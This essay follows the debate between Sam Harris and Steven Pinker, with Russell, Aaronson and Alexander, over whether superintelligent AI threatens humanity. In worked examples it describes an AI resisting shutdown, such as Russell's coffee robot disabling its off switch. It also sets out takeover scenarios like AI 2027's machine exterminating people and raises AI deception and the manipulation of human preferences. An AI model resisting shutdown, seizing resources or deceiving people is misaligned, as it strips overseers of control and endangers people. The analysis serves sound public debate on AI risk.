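# Sam Harris and Steven Pinker on the Risk of Superintelligent AI

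## How the disagreement arose

Sam Harris and Steven Pinker disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Harris, an American writer and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, thinks that machines far more intelligent than people will eventually arrive, and that nobody yet knows how to keep them from displacing humans. Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, made his name with popular books on language and the mind and later wrote two on human progress. He thinks that the fear rests on mistakes about what intelligence is, and that spreading it may do harm. Both men see themselves as defenders of science and reason, so neither can easily dismiss the other's view as superstition.

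Four terms come up often. *Superintelligence* means a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is less demanding and means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects, so a war that killed a billion people might not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users actually want. A machine that follows an instruction exactly can still do something its makers would have hated.

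### Before AI came into it

Harris and Pinker knew each other long before either commented on superintelligence. According to Sam Harris' *The Great Debate* (2010), they sat on a panel together at Arizona State University on 6 November 2010, alongside the philosophers Peter Singer, Patricia Churchland and Simon Blackburn and the physicist Lawrence Krauss. The panel discussed what evolutionary theory and neuroscience mean for morality.

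A written interview followed when Pinker published *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of the decline of violence. In his introduction to the interview, *Steven Pinker Talks End of Violence With Sam Harris*, Harris called Pinker a friend, an occasional mentor and an adviser to his nonprofit foundation. The interview does not discuss AI, but Harris's last question resembles their later disagreement. He worried that technology was making it easier for one person to harm vast numbers of others, and that a single event, such as a hugely successful act of bioterrorism, could disrupt the peaceful trend Pinker had described.

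Pinker replied that he doubted terrorists would get hold of a loose nuclear weapon or engineer a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. He added that even a very large death toll from one renegade would be a misleading indicator of the state of the world if nearly everyone else was appalled and went on living peacefully. He also argued that people overrate weapons as a cause of violence, since human intentions matter far more.

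These answers are reasonable for terrorism but apply poorly to an existential risk. The second doesn't help, because extinction would leave no appalled majority to continue the trend. The third assumes that the relevant intentions are human, and one of the points Harris and Pinker would later dispute is whether a machine could have dangerous aims of its own. The first answer, that the disaster is unlikely, could still hold, and in most of what he has since written about AI, Pinker tries to show that it is right.

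### A book about progress with a chapter on doom

Pinker's next big book on the subject, *Enlightenment Now: The Case for Reason, Science, Humanism, and Progress*, came out on 13 February 2018. In an interview that March, reported in Allan Vorda's *A New Enlightenment*, Pinker said that one source of the book was data showing improvement in areas he had not covered in *Better Angels*. He uses fifteen measures of human wellbeing to argue that health, prosperity, safety, peace and happiness have tended to rise around the world. He credits this to the Enlightenment values of reason, science and humanism, and spends the last three chapters defending them against people he thinks would give them up.

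*Enlightenment Now* has a chapter called "Existential Threats" partly because past progress doesn't guarantee future progress. Pinker had told Harris as much in 2011, when he said that violence had fallen in the past but that this did not mean it could never increase again. A reader could accept every graph in the book and still think that a single catastrophe, perhaps one made possible by science, was about to end all that progress. Pinker needed separate arguments to answer that concern.

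Pinker also wanted to attack the fear itself. He argues that sowing fear about hypothetical disasters can endanger humanity, and he cites the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as examples. He does worry about nuclear war and climate change in the chapter, and he concedes that he cannot promise that a global catastrophe will never happen. He advises treating such dangers as problems to solve rather than as impending apocalypses.

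Pinker is much more dismissive about AI. He compares the alarm to the scare over the Y2K bug, a programming fault that people expected to cripple computers at the start of 2000. He thinks that those who picture an AI takeover have confused intelligence with a will to power, two traits that happen to occur together in humans because natural selection produced us. He denies that understanding grows at the pace of computer chips, since people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, not by running a program faster. He regards AGI as a distant prospect and recommends not building a computer that could bring about doomsday. In *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) made the same point about the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a powerful AI is given the single goal of making paperclips and consumes everything,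 including people, to do so. He wrote that no one would ever build such a machine, precisely because of the havoc it might cause, and noted that even his food processor has a safety guard.

People who worry about alignment think that engineers could build a doomsday machine by accident while trying to make something useful. Hardly anybody fears that engineers will build one on purpose, so Pinker's advice, "don't build one," doesn't address the main concern. His reply depends on how much a machine must understand before anyone would call it intelligent or put it in charge of anything.

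The book's pages on AI drew objections before most people could buy it. In January 2018 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called *Enlightenment Now* his new favourite book, and Viking, the publisher, brought the release forward by two weeks to meet demand. But Gates also thought that Pinker was too quick to dismiss the idea that AI could lead to human extinction. Elon Musk objected less politely. On 3 March, Morris (2018) reported in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments* that Musk had accused Pinker on Twitter of not understanding the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI. Musk said general AI would have a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function", by which he seems to have meant a goal with no natural stopping point.

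### Harris's case

Harris had made his own case two years earlier, in a 2016 TED talk entitled "Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?". He argued that if a physical system can have intelligence, and if people keep improving their machines at any speed, machines will eventually surpass us unless some disaster stops the work. He thought such machines could harm us without hating us, and compared our position with that of ants, which people mostly leave alone until they are in the way of a building. He also worried that a government might do something desperate if it believed a rival was about to have a superintelligence. In February 2018, the month Pinker's book came out, Harris discussed the subject again in a podcast episode called "AI: Racing Toward the Brink" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. The page *Sam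 Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists topics including the nature of intelligence, the alignment problem, the possibility of a future AI deceiving people, and the difficulty of getting competing developers to coordinate.

By the end of that February, Harris and Pinker had each recently stated his view in public, and the two views could hardly both be right. They were due to appear on stage together within weeks.

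### The evening at the Dolby Theatre

On 14 March 2018, Harris interviewed Pinker about *Enlightenment Now* at the Dolby Theatre in Hollywood. The interview was the first event of the Waking Up Book Club, which took its name from Harris's podcast at the time, and was streamed live, according to Harris's *Live with Steven Pinker*.

Harris and Pinker discussed AI at the Dolby Theatre. *Steven Pinker and Sam Harris at the Dolby Theatre*, a blog post by an audience member, lists it among the evening's topics, along with science, humanism and politics. The writer worked from memory, acknowledged gaps in it, and devoted the rest of the post to Pinker's explanation of the rise of the alt-right. A recording also went online. One listener who timed the conversation found about half an hour on the risks of AI, starting a little after the ninety-minute mark. The same listener thought that Harris was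 not at his best and that Pinker came across as more nuanced.

That is one person's opinion of how the two men performed, and it doesn't show which arguments either used. No transcript of that half hour is readily available. Both had stated their views fully elsewhere, but those statements can't show what each man conceded when the other pressed him. This account of their views on AI therefore has to rely on their separate books, talks, articles and interviews.

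### Two separate conversations

After that evening they seem to have pursued the subject separately. Harris has devoted many podcast episodes to it. The archive that accompanies Sam Harris' episode *Knowledge Work* (2024) lists conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Stuart Russell (more than once) and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Harris also spoke with the investor Marc Andreessen, a loud enthusiast for AI who does not share his fears, in an episode billed as a debate about its future. Pinker does not appear as a guest in the list, which runs to April 2024. The list skips some episode numbers, so his absence is good evidence that he was not a regular guest but weaker evidence that he never came on.

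Pinker, meanwhile, argued with other people. He discussed superintelligence with Russell on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. Harris had been the guest on the previous episode, talking about global priorities. In 2022 Pinker had a long written exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about how far AI systems could improve.

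Harris remains worried. Six years after his TED talk, Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, reminded him of it and asked whether he was now optimistic about humanity's chances of survival. "I can't say I'm optimistic," Harris replied, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!* In September 2025 he had Yudkowsky back, with Nate Soares, to discuss their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also discussed why many prominent people in technology remained sceptical of the danger, according to Sam Harris' *Can We Survive AI?* (2025). In another episode, Sam Harris' *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), released on 10 April, he and the technology ethicist Tristan Harris discussed the race between AI companies and the prospects for cooperation between the United States and China.

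### The exchange of autumn 2026

The fullest public argument over Pinker's position began in September 2026 with a different opponent, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast with two endings, in one of which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. He and Pinker had already encountered each other on the subject in the 2022 exchange with Aaronson.

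- 20 September: Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts about AI, challenged him on X to a public debate.
- 26 September: Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, turned the challenge down in the magazine *Quillette*. He described formal debates as a spectator sport and said that he had taken part in only one.
- 6 October: Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on his blog, answering Pinker's arguments in writing.
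- 23 November: Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, responded at much greater length, again in *Quillette*.

Four days after the essay appeared, Pinker discussed the same theme as a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

Harris had no visible part in this. Alexander issued the challenge on his own behalf, and he and Pinker exchanged the letters. When Pinker explained in November how the exchange had started, he traced it to the scepticism he had expressed in *Enlightenment Now* and to the social-media posts that had provoked Alexander, and did not mention the evening with Harris.

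## How far machine intelligence could go

Harris thinks that superintelligence follows from very little. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, his 2016 TED talk, told anyone who doubted that it was possible to find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
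3. Humans probably do not stand anywhere near the peak of intelligence.

Harris regards the claim that physical systems can be intelligent as hardly an assumption, because brains are made of atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects. He expects people to keep improving AI because intelligence is so useful to them. They want cures for Alzheimer's and cancer, and a better understanding of economies and the climate. The only things he can imagine stopping them for good are disasters such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. He does not consider a deliberate decision to stop, and says there is "no brake to pull".

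Harris supported the claim about the peak of intelligence with a picture more than an argument. He put a chicken at one end of a scale, ordinary people further along and the mathematician John von Neumann beyond them, and said that the scale very likely ran on much further. Scott Aaronson later gave a better reason in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). He pointed out that the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy budget all restricted the size of the human brain. A data centre can be much larger. Aaronson added that evolution had no reason to make anyone good at algebraic number theory.

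Harris's three assumptions need a fourth, that the improvements don't dwindle too soon. He says that if the three are true, the rate of progress doesn't matter, since any progress will get us to superintelligence if it continues. But progress can continue forever without reaching a given level, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises at every step and never reaches 1. If humans are far from the peak of intelligence, then physics permits much smarter minds, but the methods engineers actually have could still plateau below the human level. The fourth assumption is plausible, but much of the later argument is about it.

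Even with that addition, the argument doesn't show when such a machine would be built. Harris doesn't think it needs to, because nobody knows how long it would take to learn to build one safely, and fifty years might not be enough. The argument also doesn't show that the machine would be dangerous, because that depends on its goals.

### A million times faster

Harris also argued that a machine could surpass people through speed alone. He asked his audience to imagine an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He said that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think that much faster than the people who built it and do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week.

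Harris's figure of 20,000 years is about right, since a million weeks is about 19,200 years. He also said, by the same calculation, that a six-month lead over a rival amounts to 500,000 years. He was less careful in his later interview with Steven Bartlett. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he gave the fast thinkers two weeks but still credited them with 20,000 years, when the correct figure is about 38,000.

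The inference from fast circuits to fast thought is weaker. It holds only if the machine reaches an idea in roughly as many successive operations as a brain does. If it needs a thousand times as many, its speed advantage falls from a millionfold to a thousandfold, which would still be enormous.

A bigger problem is that the 20,000 years of *work* the machine does in the talk became 20,000 years of *progress* in the interview, and the two are not the same. Researchers at MIT spend much of their time running experiments, and thinking faster wouldn't speed up an experiment that has to wait for cells to divide.

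### Pinker's gadgets

The question of how far machine intelligence could go is close to the centre of Pinker's reply. In a passage that Alexander quotes from the September 2026 letter, Pinker complains that the prophets of doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and then an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others. He also repeats his point from *Enlightenment Now* that knowledge has to come from testing ideas against the world.

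Pinker explained his reasoning for this in an essay he wrote four years earlier, which Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* with a reply of his own and a rejoinder from Pinker. In the essay, Pinker accepts that machines can outdo brains but objects to the word "general". He says that an artificial system can exceed a natural one while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

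Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Without both a goal and an environment, he argues, the word has no meaning. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to throw the game, and a strategy that is smart under professional rules may be stupid under college rules. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Engineers can build an excellent driver, translator or protein-folding predictor without caring whether the driver would also make a good babysitter. He doesn't expect this work to lead to superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

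Sarah Constantin, a blogger and friend of Aaronson's, pointed out an apparent inconsistency in Pinker's position. He defends IQ testing, including *g*, the general factor psychologists derive from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Constantin asked why a machine couldn't have more *g* than people if it measures something real in them. Pinker answered that *g* summarises differences among humans, like a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better suspension, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

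Pinker also compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. Anyone can list those powers and would recognise them, but no single physiology underlies both flight and X-ray vision, and no amount of steroids would produce them. Aaronson thought this conceded a lot. Pinker had seemed to be saying that the idea of superintelligence made no sense. Now he seemed to be saying that it made sense but that nobody could build one, which is an engineering claim and needs engineering evidence.

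I think Aaronson is right about this, and the definition doesn't help Pinker as much as it first appears to.

Harris's argument doesn't require intelligence to be one number. Even if intelligence is a long list of separate abilities, his worry applies as soon as machines beat people at every important one, whether one machine does so or a thousand gadgets do. Pinker's account sets no limit on how good the gadgets can get.

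### Einstein in a hurry

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence either, so he gave an example. He imagined a program that would say whatever Einstein would say in any situation, but that thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein had in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, whereas Einstein needed about a year and then another ten. If nothing else, the program could simulate his brain neuron by neuron, which is possible in principle if thinking is computation. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies, and asked what would be left for the original humans to do beyond understanding the results and carrying them out.

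Pinker was unimpressed, partly because "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein did less well with quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, a view that thinking faster would not have changed.

Pinker next objected that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster barely helps. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets the searcher cope with about ten more units, and Harris's millionfold speed-up with about twenty. Pinker wrote that what matters is knowing which tiny part of the space of theories to search.

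That's true, but Aaronson called it a switcheroo. His imaginary program already had Einstein's talent for finding the right corner before he sped it up.

Pinker's remaining objection, which is his best, is that faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take time to produce the data that guide the next round of theories. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. If a project needs nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, making the thinking a million times faster cuts the nine months to about 24 seconds. The project still takes three months, so it is only four times as fast overall.

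Aaronson had partly conceded this when he said that his Einstein would face an excruciating wait for the human physicists to report back. But the wait need not always be three months. A better theorist may need fewer experiments or choose more informative ones, and many copies can run different experiments at once. How much this helps will differ between sciences, and in pure mathematics there may be no wait at all.

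### Machines that build better machines

Harris expects machines smarter than people to start improving themselves. He calls what could follow an "intelligence explosion," a phrase from the mathematician I. J. Good. In this process, also known as recursive self-improvement, each version of an AI builds a better one.

Whether repeated redesign leads to an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), so in principle any number of redesigns could fit within two years. If every redesign takes a year, progress is steady and there is no explosion. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get smarter, progress slows.

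In his 2022 essay, Pinker put "foom", slang for a sudden runaway of this kind, on a list of things that will not happen. He argues, as he does against superintelligence in general, that intelligence is not an all-purpose quantity the machine can keep increasing, and that a new design has to be tested in the world. If training and testing each version takes at least three months, there can be at most four versions a year, however fast the machine computes.

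This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could go from human-level to godlike intelligence over a weekend, but a weaker reason to doubt self-improvement over several years. AI research experiments run mostly on computers, so they need chips and electricity but don't have to wait for patients to recover or probes to reach Jupiter. Designing AI systems is also a goal in an environment, so by Pinker's definition somebody could build a very good gadget for it.

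Pinker also objects more generally to arguments of this type. In a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people worried about AI stack one dubious assumption on another until they end up far from anything plausible, and that each one multiplies their ignorance. This objection has some force against detailed runaway scenarios, but much less against the simpler claim that machines will eventually surpass people, which needs only Harris's three assumptions and the one about diminishing returns.

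### The forecasting record

Alexander's October 2026 letter mostly avoids the question of what intelligence is. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass human beings. (The GPT models are OpenAI's language models, programs that learned from huge quantities of text.) He grants that the improvement will level off eventually, but he knows of no compelling argument for putting the plateau at any particular point, including just below human level.

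Alexander says that in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker began to doubt that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fail at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. In 2022 Alexander predicted that bigger models would overcome this. Pinker wrote on Aaronson's blog, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought that enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question correctly.

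In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander responded with a chart showing how it had improved since.

This is a poor record, though a bit less damning than Alexander makes it sound, because doubting exponential improvement is not the same as denying improvement. Pinker also wrote in 2022 that even if the blunders went away, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI, a concept he considers meaningless. That protects his theory from the failed forecast, but if the theory is compatible with any amount of progress, it can't be a reason to expect progress to stop.

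The technology surprised Aaronson as well as Pinker. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes a comment in which Aaronson says that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", the rise of large neural networks that produced the GPT models. He used to tell people that computing cycles weren't "magical pixie dust", and that finding out what to do with them might take centuries of research.

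In his one argument about the nature of intelligence, Alexander cites studies that found something like *g* in rats and primates, and related work on birds. He says that AI models show the same pattern. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

Pinker's car ratings are a partial answer. A new car beats one from 1960 on its engine, brakes and radio because everything about cars has improved, and no "general car factor" is needed to explain it. Newer AI models likewise have more computing power behind them. The explanation hardly matters for forecasting. If most abilities have risen together through six generations, it's reasonable to expect them to keep doing so for a while, but the correlation doesn't guarantee that every important ability will keep up.

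Pinker maintained his position in his November essay. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, but deducts half because he needed fifty pages. It also has Rand ask Alexander, "Smarter at what?"

### What the machines of 2026 can do

By late 2026 that question had some answers. Mathematics should suit Harris's argument best, because a proof needs no laboratory. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, about the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

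That comes to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working without a break. This is far less than 20,000 years of work a week, and many agents working in parallel are not the same as one very fast mind. Still, the machines did the work in less than four days and got a result that had eluded mathematicians for generations. People dispute how much of the idea came from the machines. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

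Protein design is a fairer test of Pinker's point about experiments. In November OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a job usually done by specialised biology models, although specialised models did help to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*, and it took laboratory tests to find out which. At that rate a researcher needs about nine tests for each success. If half the designs worked, the researcher would need about two. Greater intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments, as Harris would hope, but researchers still have to run some.

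OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, shows how uneven a single system's abilities can be. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, it scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The best models had scored under 1% in March. But when Astra failed to answer factual questions correctly in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer.

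Pinker could fairly call this a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. But the weakness doesn't look permanent in such machines, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed only 4% of the time on the same firm's test a few weeks earlier.

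## Whether a more intelligent machine would threaten people

A machine can be much better than people at something and still be harmless, as a pocket calculator is. So anyone who thinks superintelligence would be dangerous has to say where the danger would come from. One answer is that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Another is that a capable machine with the wrong goal would do terrible damage in pursuing it, even without such a wish. Pinker has a very good argument against the first answer, but Harris doesn't hold that view.

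### Being smart and wanting something

Pinker made the argument before *Enlightenment Now* came out. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a version from the website Edge.org, in which he complains that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

Pinker argues that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't determine what those goals are. In his view, humans are intelligent and also want status and resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Ancestors who let their rivals take all the food and mates left few descendants. Engineers don't have to put a machine through such a competition, so it need not have those desires.

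In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science adaptation of the AI passage in the book, Pinker writes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He adds that a designed AI could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

People who worry about AI mostly accept this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the underlying idea the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker recognises it as his own view. In his podcast conversation with Stuart Russell, transcribed in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he described the term as a "fancy-schmancy" name for David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

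But the thesis is no more comforting than alarming, because a superintelligence that could have the goals of a shmoo could also have those of a tyrant, or goals that have nothing to do with people. Pinker did tell Russell that reasoning can lead towards morality. He argued that once my interests depend on how you treat me, I can't persuade you that only my interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This argument gives people a good reason to treat each other fairly, but it has much less force for a machine that doesn't need anything from us.

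The contrast between evolved and designed minds is also less sharp than Pinker makes it. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a large neural network until its behaviour scores well. They don't install its goals the way they install brakes in a car, and they may not know what those goals are when they finish. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown, not crafted. Training doesn't make a network compete for mates, so Pinker is still right that domination isn't part of intelligence, but we can't infer from his argument what goals a trained system will have.

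### Harris's ants

In his TED talk, Harris said that a machine could be so much more competent than people that "the slightest divergence" between its goals and ours could destroy us. He considered this more likely than an attack by an army of malicious robots, which he called a caricature.

Harris feared that machines could treat us with the same disregard we show ants, whether or not the machines were conscious. People sometimes step over ants on the pavement, but "we annihilate them without a qualm" when they are in the way of a building.

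Pinker's point about natural selection doesn't answer the ant comparison, since the builder has no desire to rule over ants. But people have destroyed countless nests and ants still live almost everywhere, so indifference alone doesn't lead to extinction. An indifferent machine would wipe us out only if its goals conflicted with our presence everywhere, not just on one building site. The comparison also leaves out that people will make these machines and can try to choose their goals, whereas ants had no say in what people want. Harris replies that we may get only one chance to set up a machine correctly if it can change itself.

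The phrase "the slightest divergence" is also too strong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about their people. A machine that cared even a little about humans might leave them plenty of room if it had to give up very little to do so.

*AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander co-wrote, describes the kind of conflict that Harris's comparison lacks. In its worse ending, a superintelligence covers the land with factories and solar panels and kills the remaining people when it finds them "too much of an impediment". Pinker opens his November 2026 essay with this passage, under the heading "Really? Really?" The story may well be far-fetched, but its machine treats people as the builder treats the ants, without an alpha male's motives.

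### The robot that can't fetch the coffee

Harris still needs a reason to expect a machine's goals to conflict with ours. Russell compared superintelligent machines to humans, who have outcompeted chimpanzees. Pinker fairly objected that this comparison already assumed that the machines would compete with us.

The usual answer is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay running, gain resources and avoid interference. Russell's well-known example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stay running even without a fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off.

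Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it scores 0.9 on average. If it could disable the switch first, and doing so carried a 1% chance of spilling the coffee, it would score 0.99 on average, so it would disable the switch. A robot that delivered letters or swept floors would face the same choice.

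An engineer could subtract 0.2 from the robot's score for disabling the switch. Disabling it would then be worth only 0.79, and the robot would leave it alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rose to 50%, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would disable it again. The penalty has to be big enough for every situation the robot might meet, including ones the engineer hasn't imagined.

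Pinker gave Russell two counterexamples. His iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it in a toilet or lets the battery run down, and a bee dies when it stings an intruder to protect its colony. He concluded that a system doesn't have to maximise its own power or survival to count as intelligent.

Pinker is right that an intelligent system doesn't have to preserve itself, but this is consistent with instrumental convergence, which claims only that survival is useful for most goals most of the time. An iPhone doesn't make plans, so a shutdown can't disrupt them. The bee gives up its life because doing so serves the colony, and the coffee robot would destroy itself if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee.

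One commenter on the forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* wondered whether Pinker had never read about instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis. The transcript of his conversation with Russell, from two years before that debate, shows that Pinker already knew of both ideas. He rejected a stronger version of instrumental convergence than its defenders need for their argument.

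Others have raised better objections. Cappelen and colleagues report that some of the traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail in standard decision theory, at least if we know nothing about the AI's goals, but they consider the matter unsettled. Arepo, a forum writer who claims no expertise, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026), arguing that people have defined the idea too vaguely for it to predict much, and that on the most charitable reading it predicts the behaviour of real AI systems poorly.

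Whether the coffee robot would disable its off switch depends on its design. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance that the coffee is worth 1 to its owner, and a 10% chance that it would do harm worth −5, perhaps because the guest it is for is allergic. Suppose it also assumes that the owner knows which is true and will switch it off only if the coffee would do harm. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 on average, because the owner would prevent the harm. Disabling it is worth only 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, so the robot would leave the switch working.

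The chance of a shutdown is 10% in both versions, so whether a machine lets people stop it depends on what it believes about its own goal. Russell admitted to Pinker that his own proposal had problems too. People's preferences can change, so a machine might satisfy them by changing what people want, and nobody knows exactly which ways of influencing people are acceptable.

### A brilliant fool

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker lists the best-known stories about machines with the wrong goal. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, told to make people happy, puts them all on dopamine drips. The most famous story is the paperclip maximiser.

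Pinker thinks that these stories refute themselves. They assume that humans are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but silly enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the AI is brilliant enough to transmute elements but makes elementary blunders about what its makers meant. He says that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence itself, not extras that an engineer might forget to add. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* says that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid".

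It helps to separate what he says about the machine from what he says about its makers.

A paperclip maximiser could understand that its owner wanted a few boxes of paperclips and would be horrified by what it was doing. But if its choices depend only on the number of paperclips, the owner's horror is relevant only for predicting when he will try to switch it off. Pinker's comic example is a robot that hears "Grab the waiter" and lifts the man over its head. That robot has misunderstood the instruction, whereas the paperclip maximiser understands its instruction but has no motive to do what the owner meant.

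People are like this too. We understand that natural selection gave us a sex drive because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway. Pinker wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that he was childless by choice and that if his genes didn't like it, they could "go jump in the lake". His choice doesn't show a lack of intelligence, because he understands what his genes are "for" and would rather do other things.

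Pinker also distinguishes being smart from wanting something when he argues that an intelligent machine would not necessarily seek domination. If he is right, a machine can also be smart without wanting what its makers want. It will be good at balancing its own goals, but it will balance ours only if it shares them or has some other reason to.

Pinker's claim about the makers is stronger. No company wants the universe turned into paperclips, and a company would probably soon stop using a machine that began turning its property into them. He still called the paperclip maximiser preposterous in September 2026, and as a forecast it is. But his argument works only if the makers can tell that something is wrong with a machine's goals before they give it much power, and he and Russell disagreed on that point.

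### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Russell is a good opponent for Pinker because he doesn't expect disaster. He teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make the technology safe or put strong restrictions on it. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues expected.

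But he accused Pinker of "putting up one straw man after another". He said he knew of no serious thinker about existential risk who believed the problem was a will to dominate. He also said that Bostrom used the paperclip maximiser to show how bad people are at judging the consequences of an innocent-looking goal, and never meant it as a likely way for humanity to end.

Pinker agreed that an extremely powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, but said it would be "self-evidently unintelligent". He added that even a car is designed with more than one goal, since it has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine.

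Russell said the number of goals was irrelevant. However many goals a machine has, they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave out things people care about. His example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it as a human value, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

A powerful optimiser tends to push whatever its makers left out of its goals to an extreme. A town might ask an AI to plan its land use and give it a thousand goals, including housing, jobs and short commutes, but forget about parks. If building on a park improved any of those goals even slightly and harmed none of the others, the AI would build on it, and then on the next one, until no parks were left. Adding more goals to the list would help only if they happened to include parks.

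Pinker never really answered this. He kept repeating that the scare stories all involve a single goal, and Russell invited him to write down the correct objective so that Bostrom and others could look for flaws in it.

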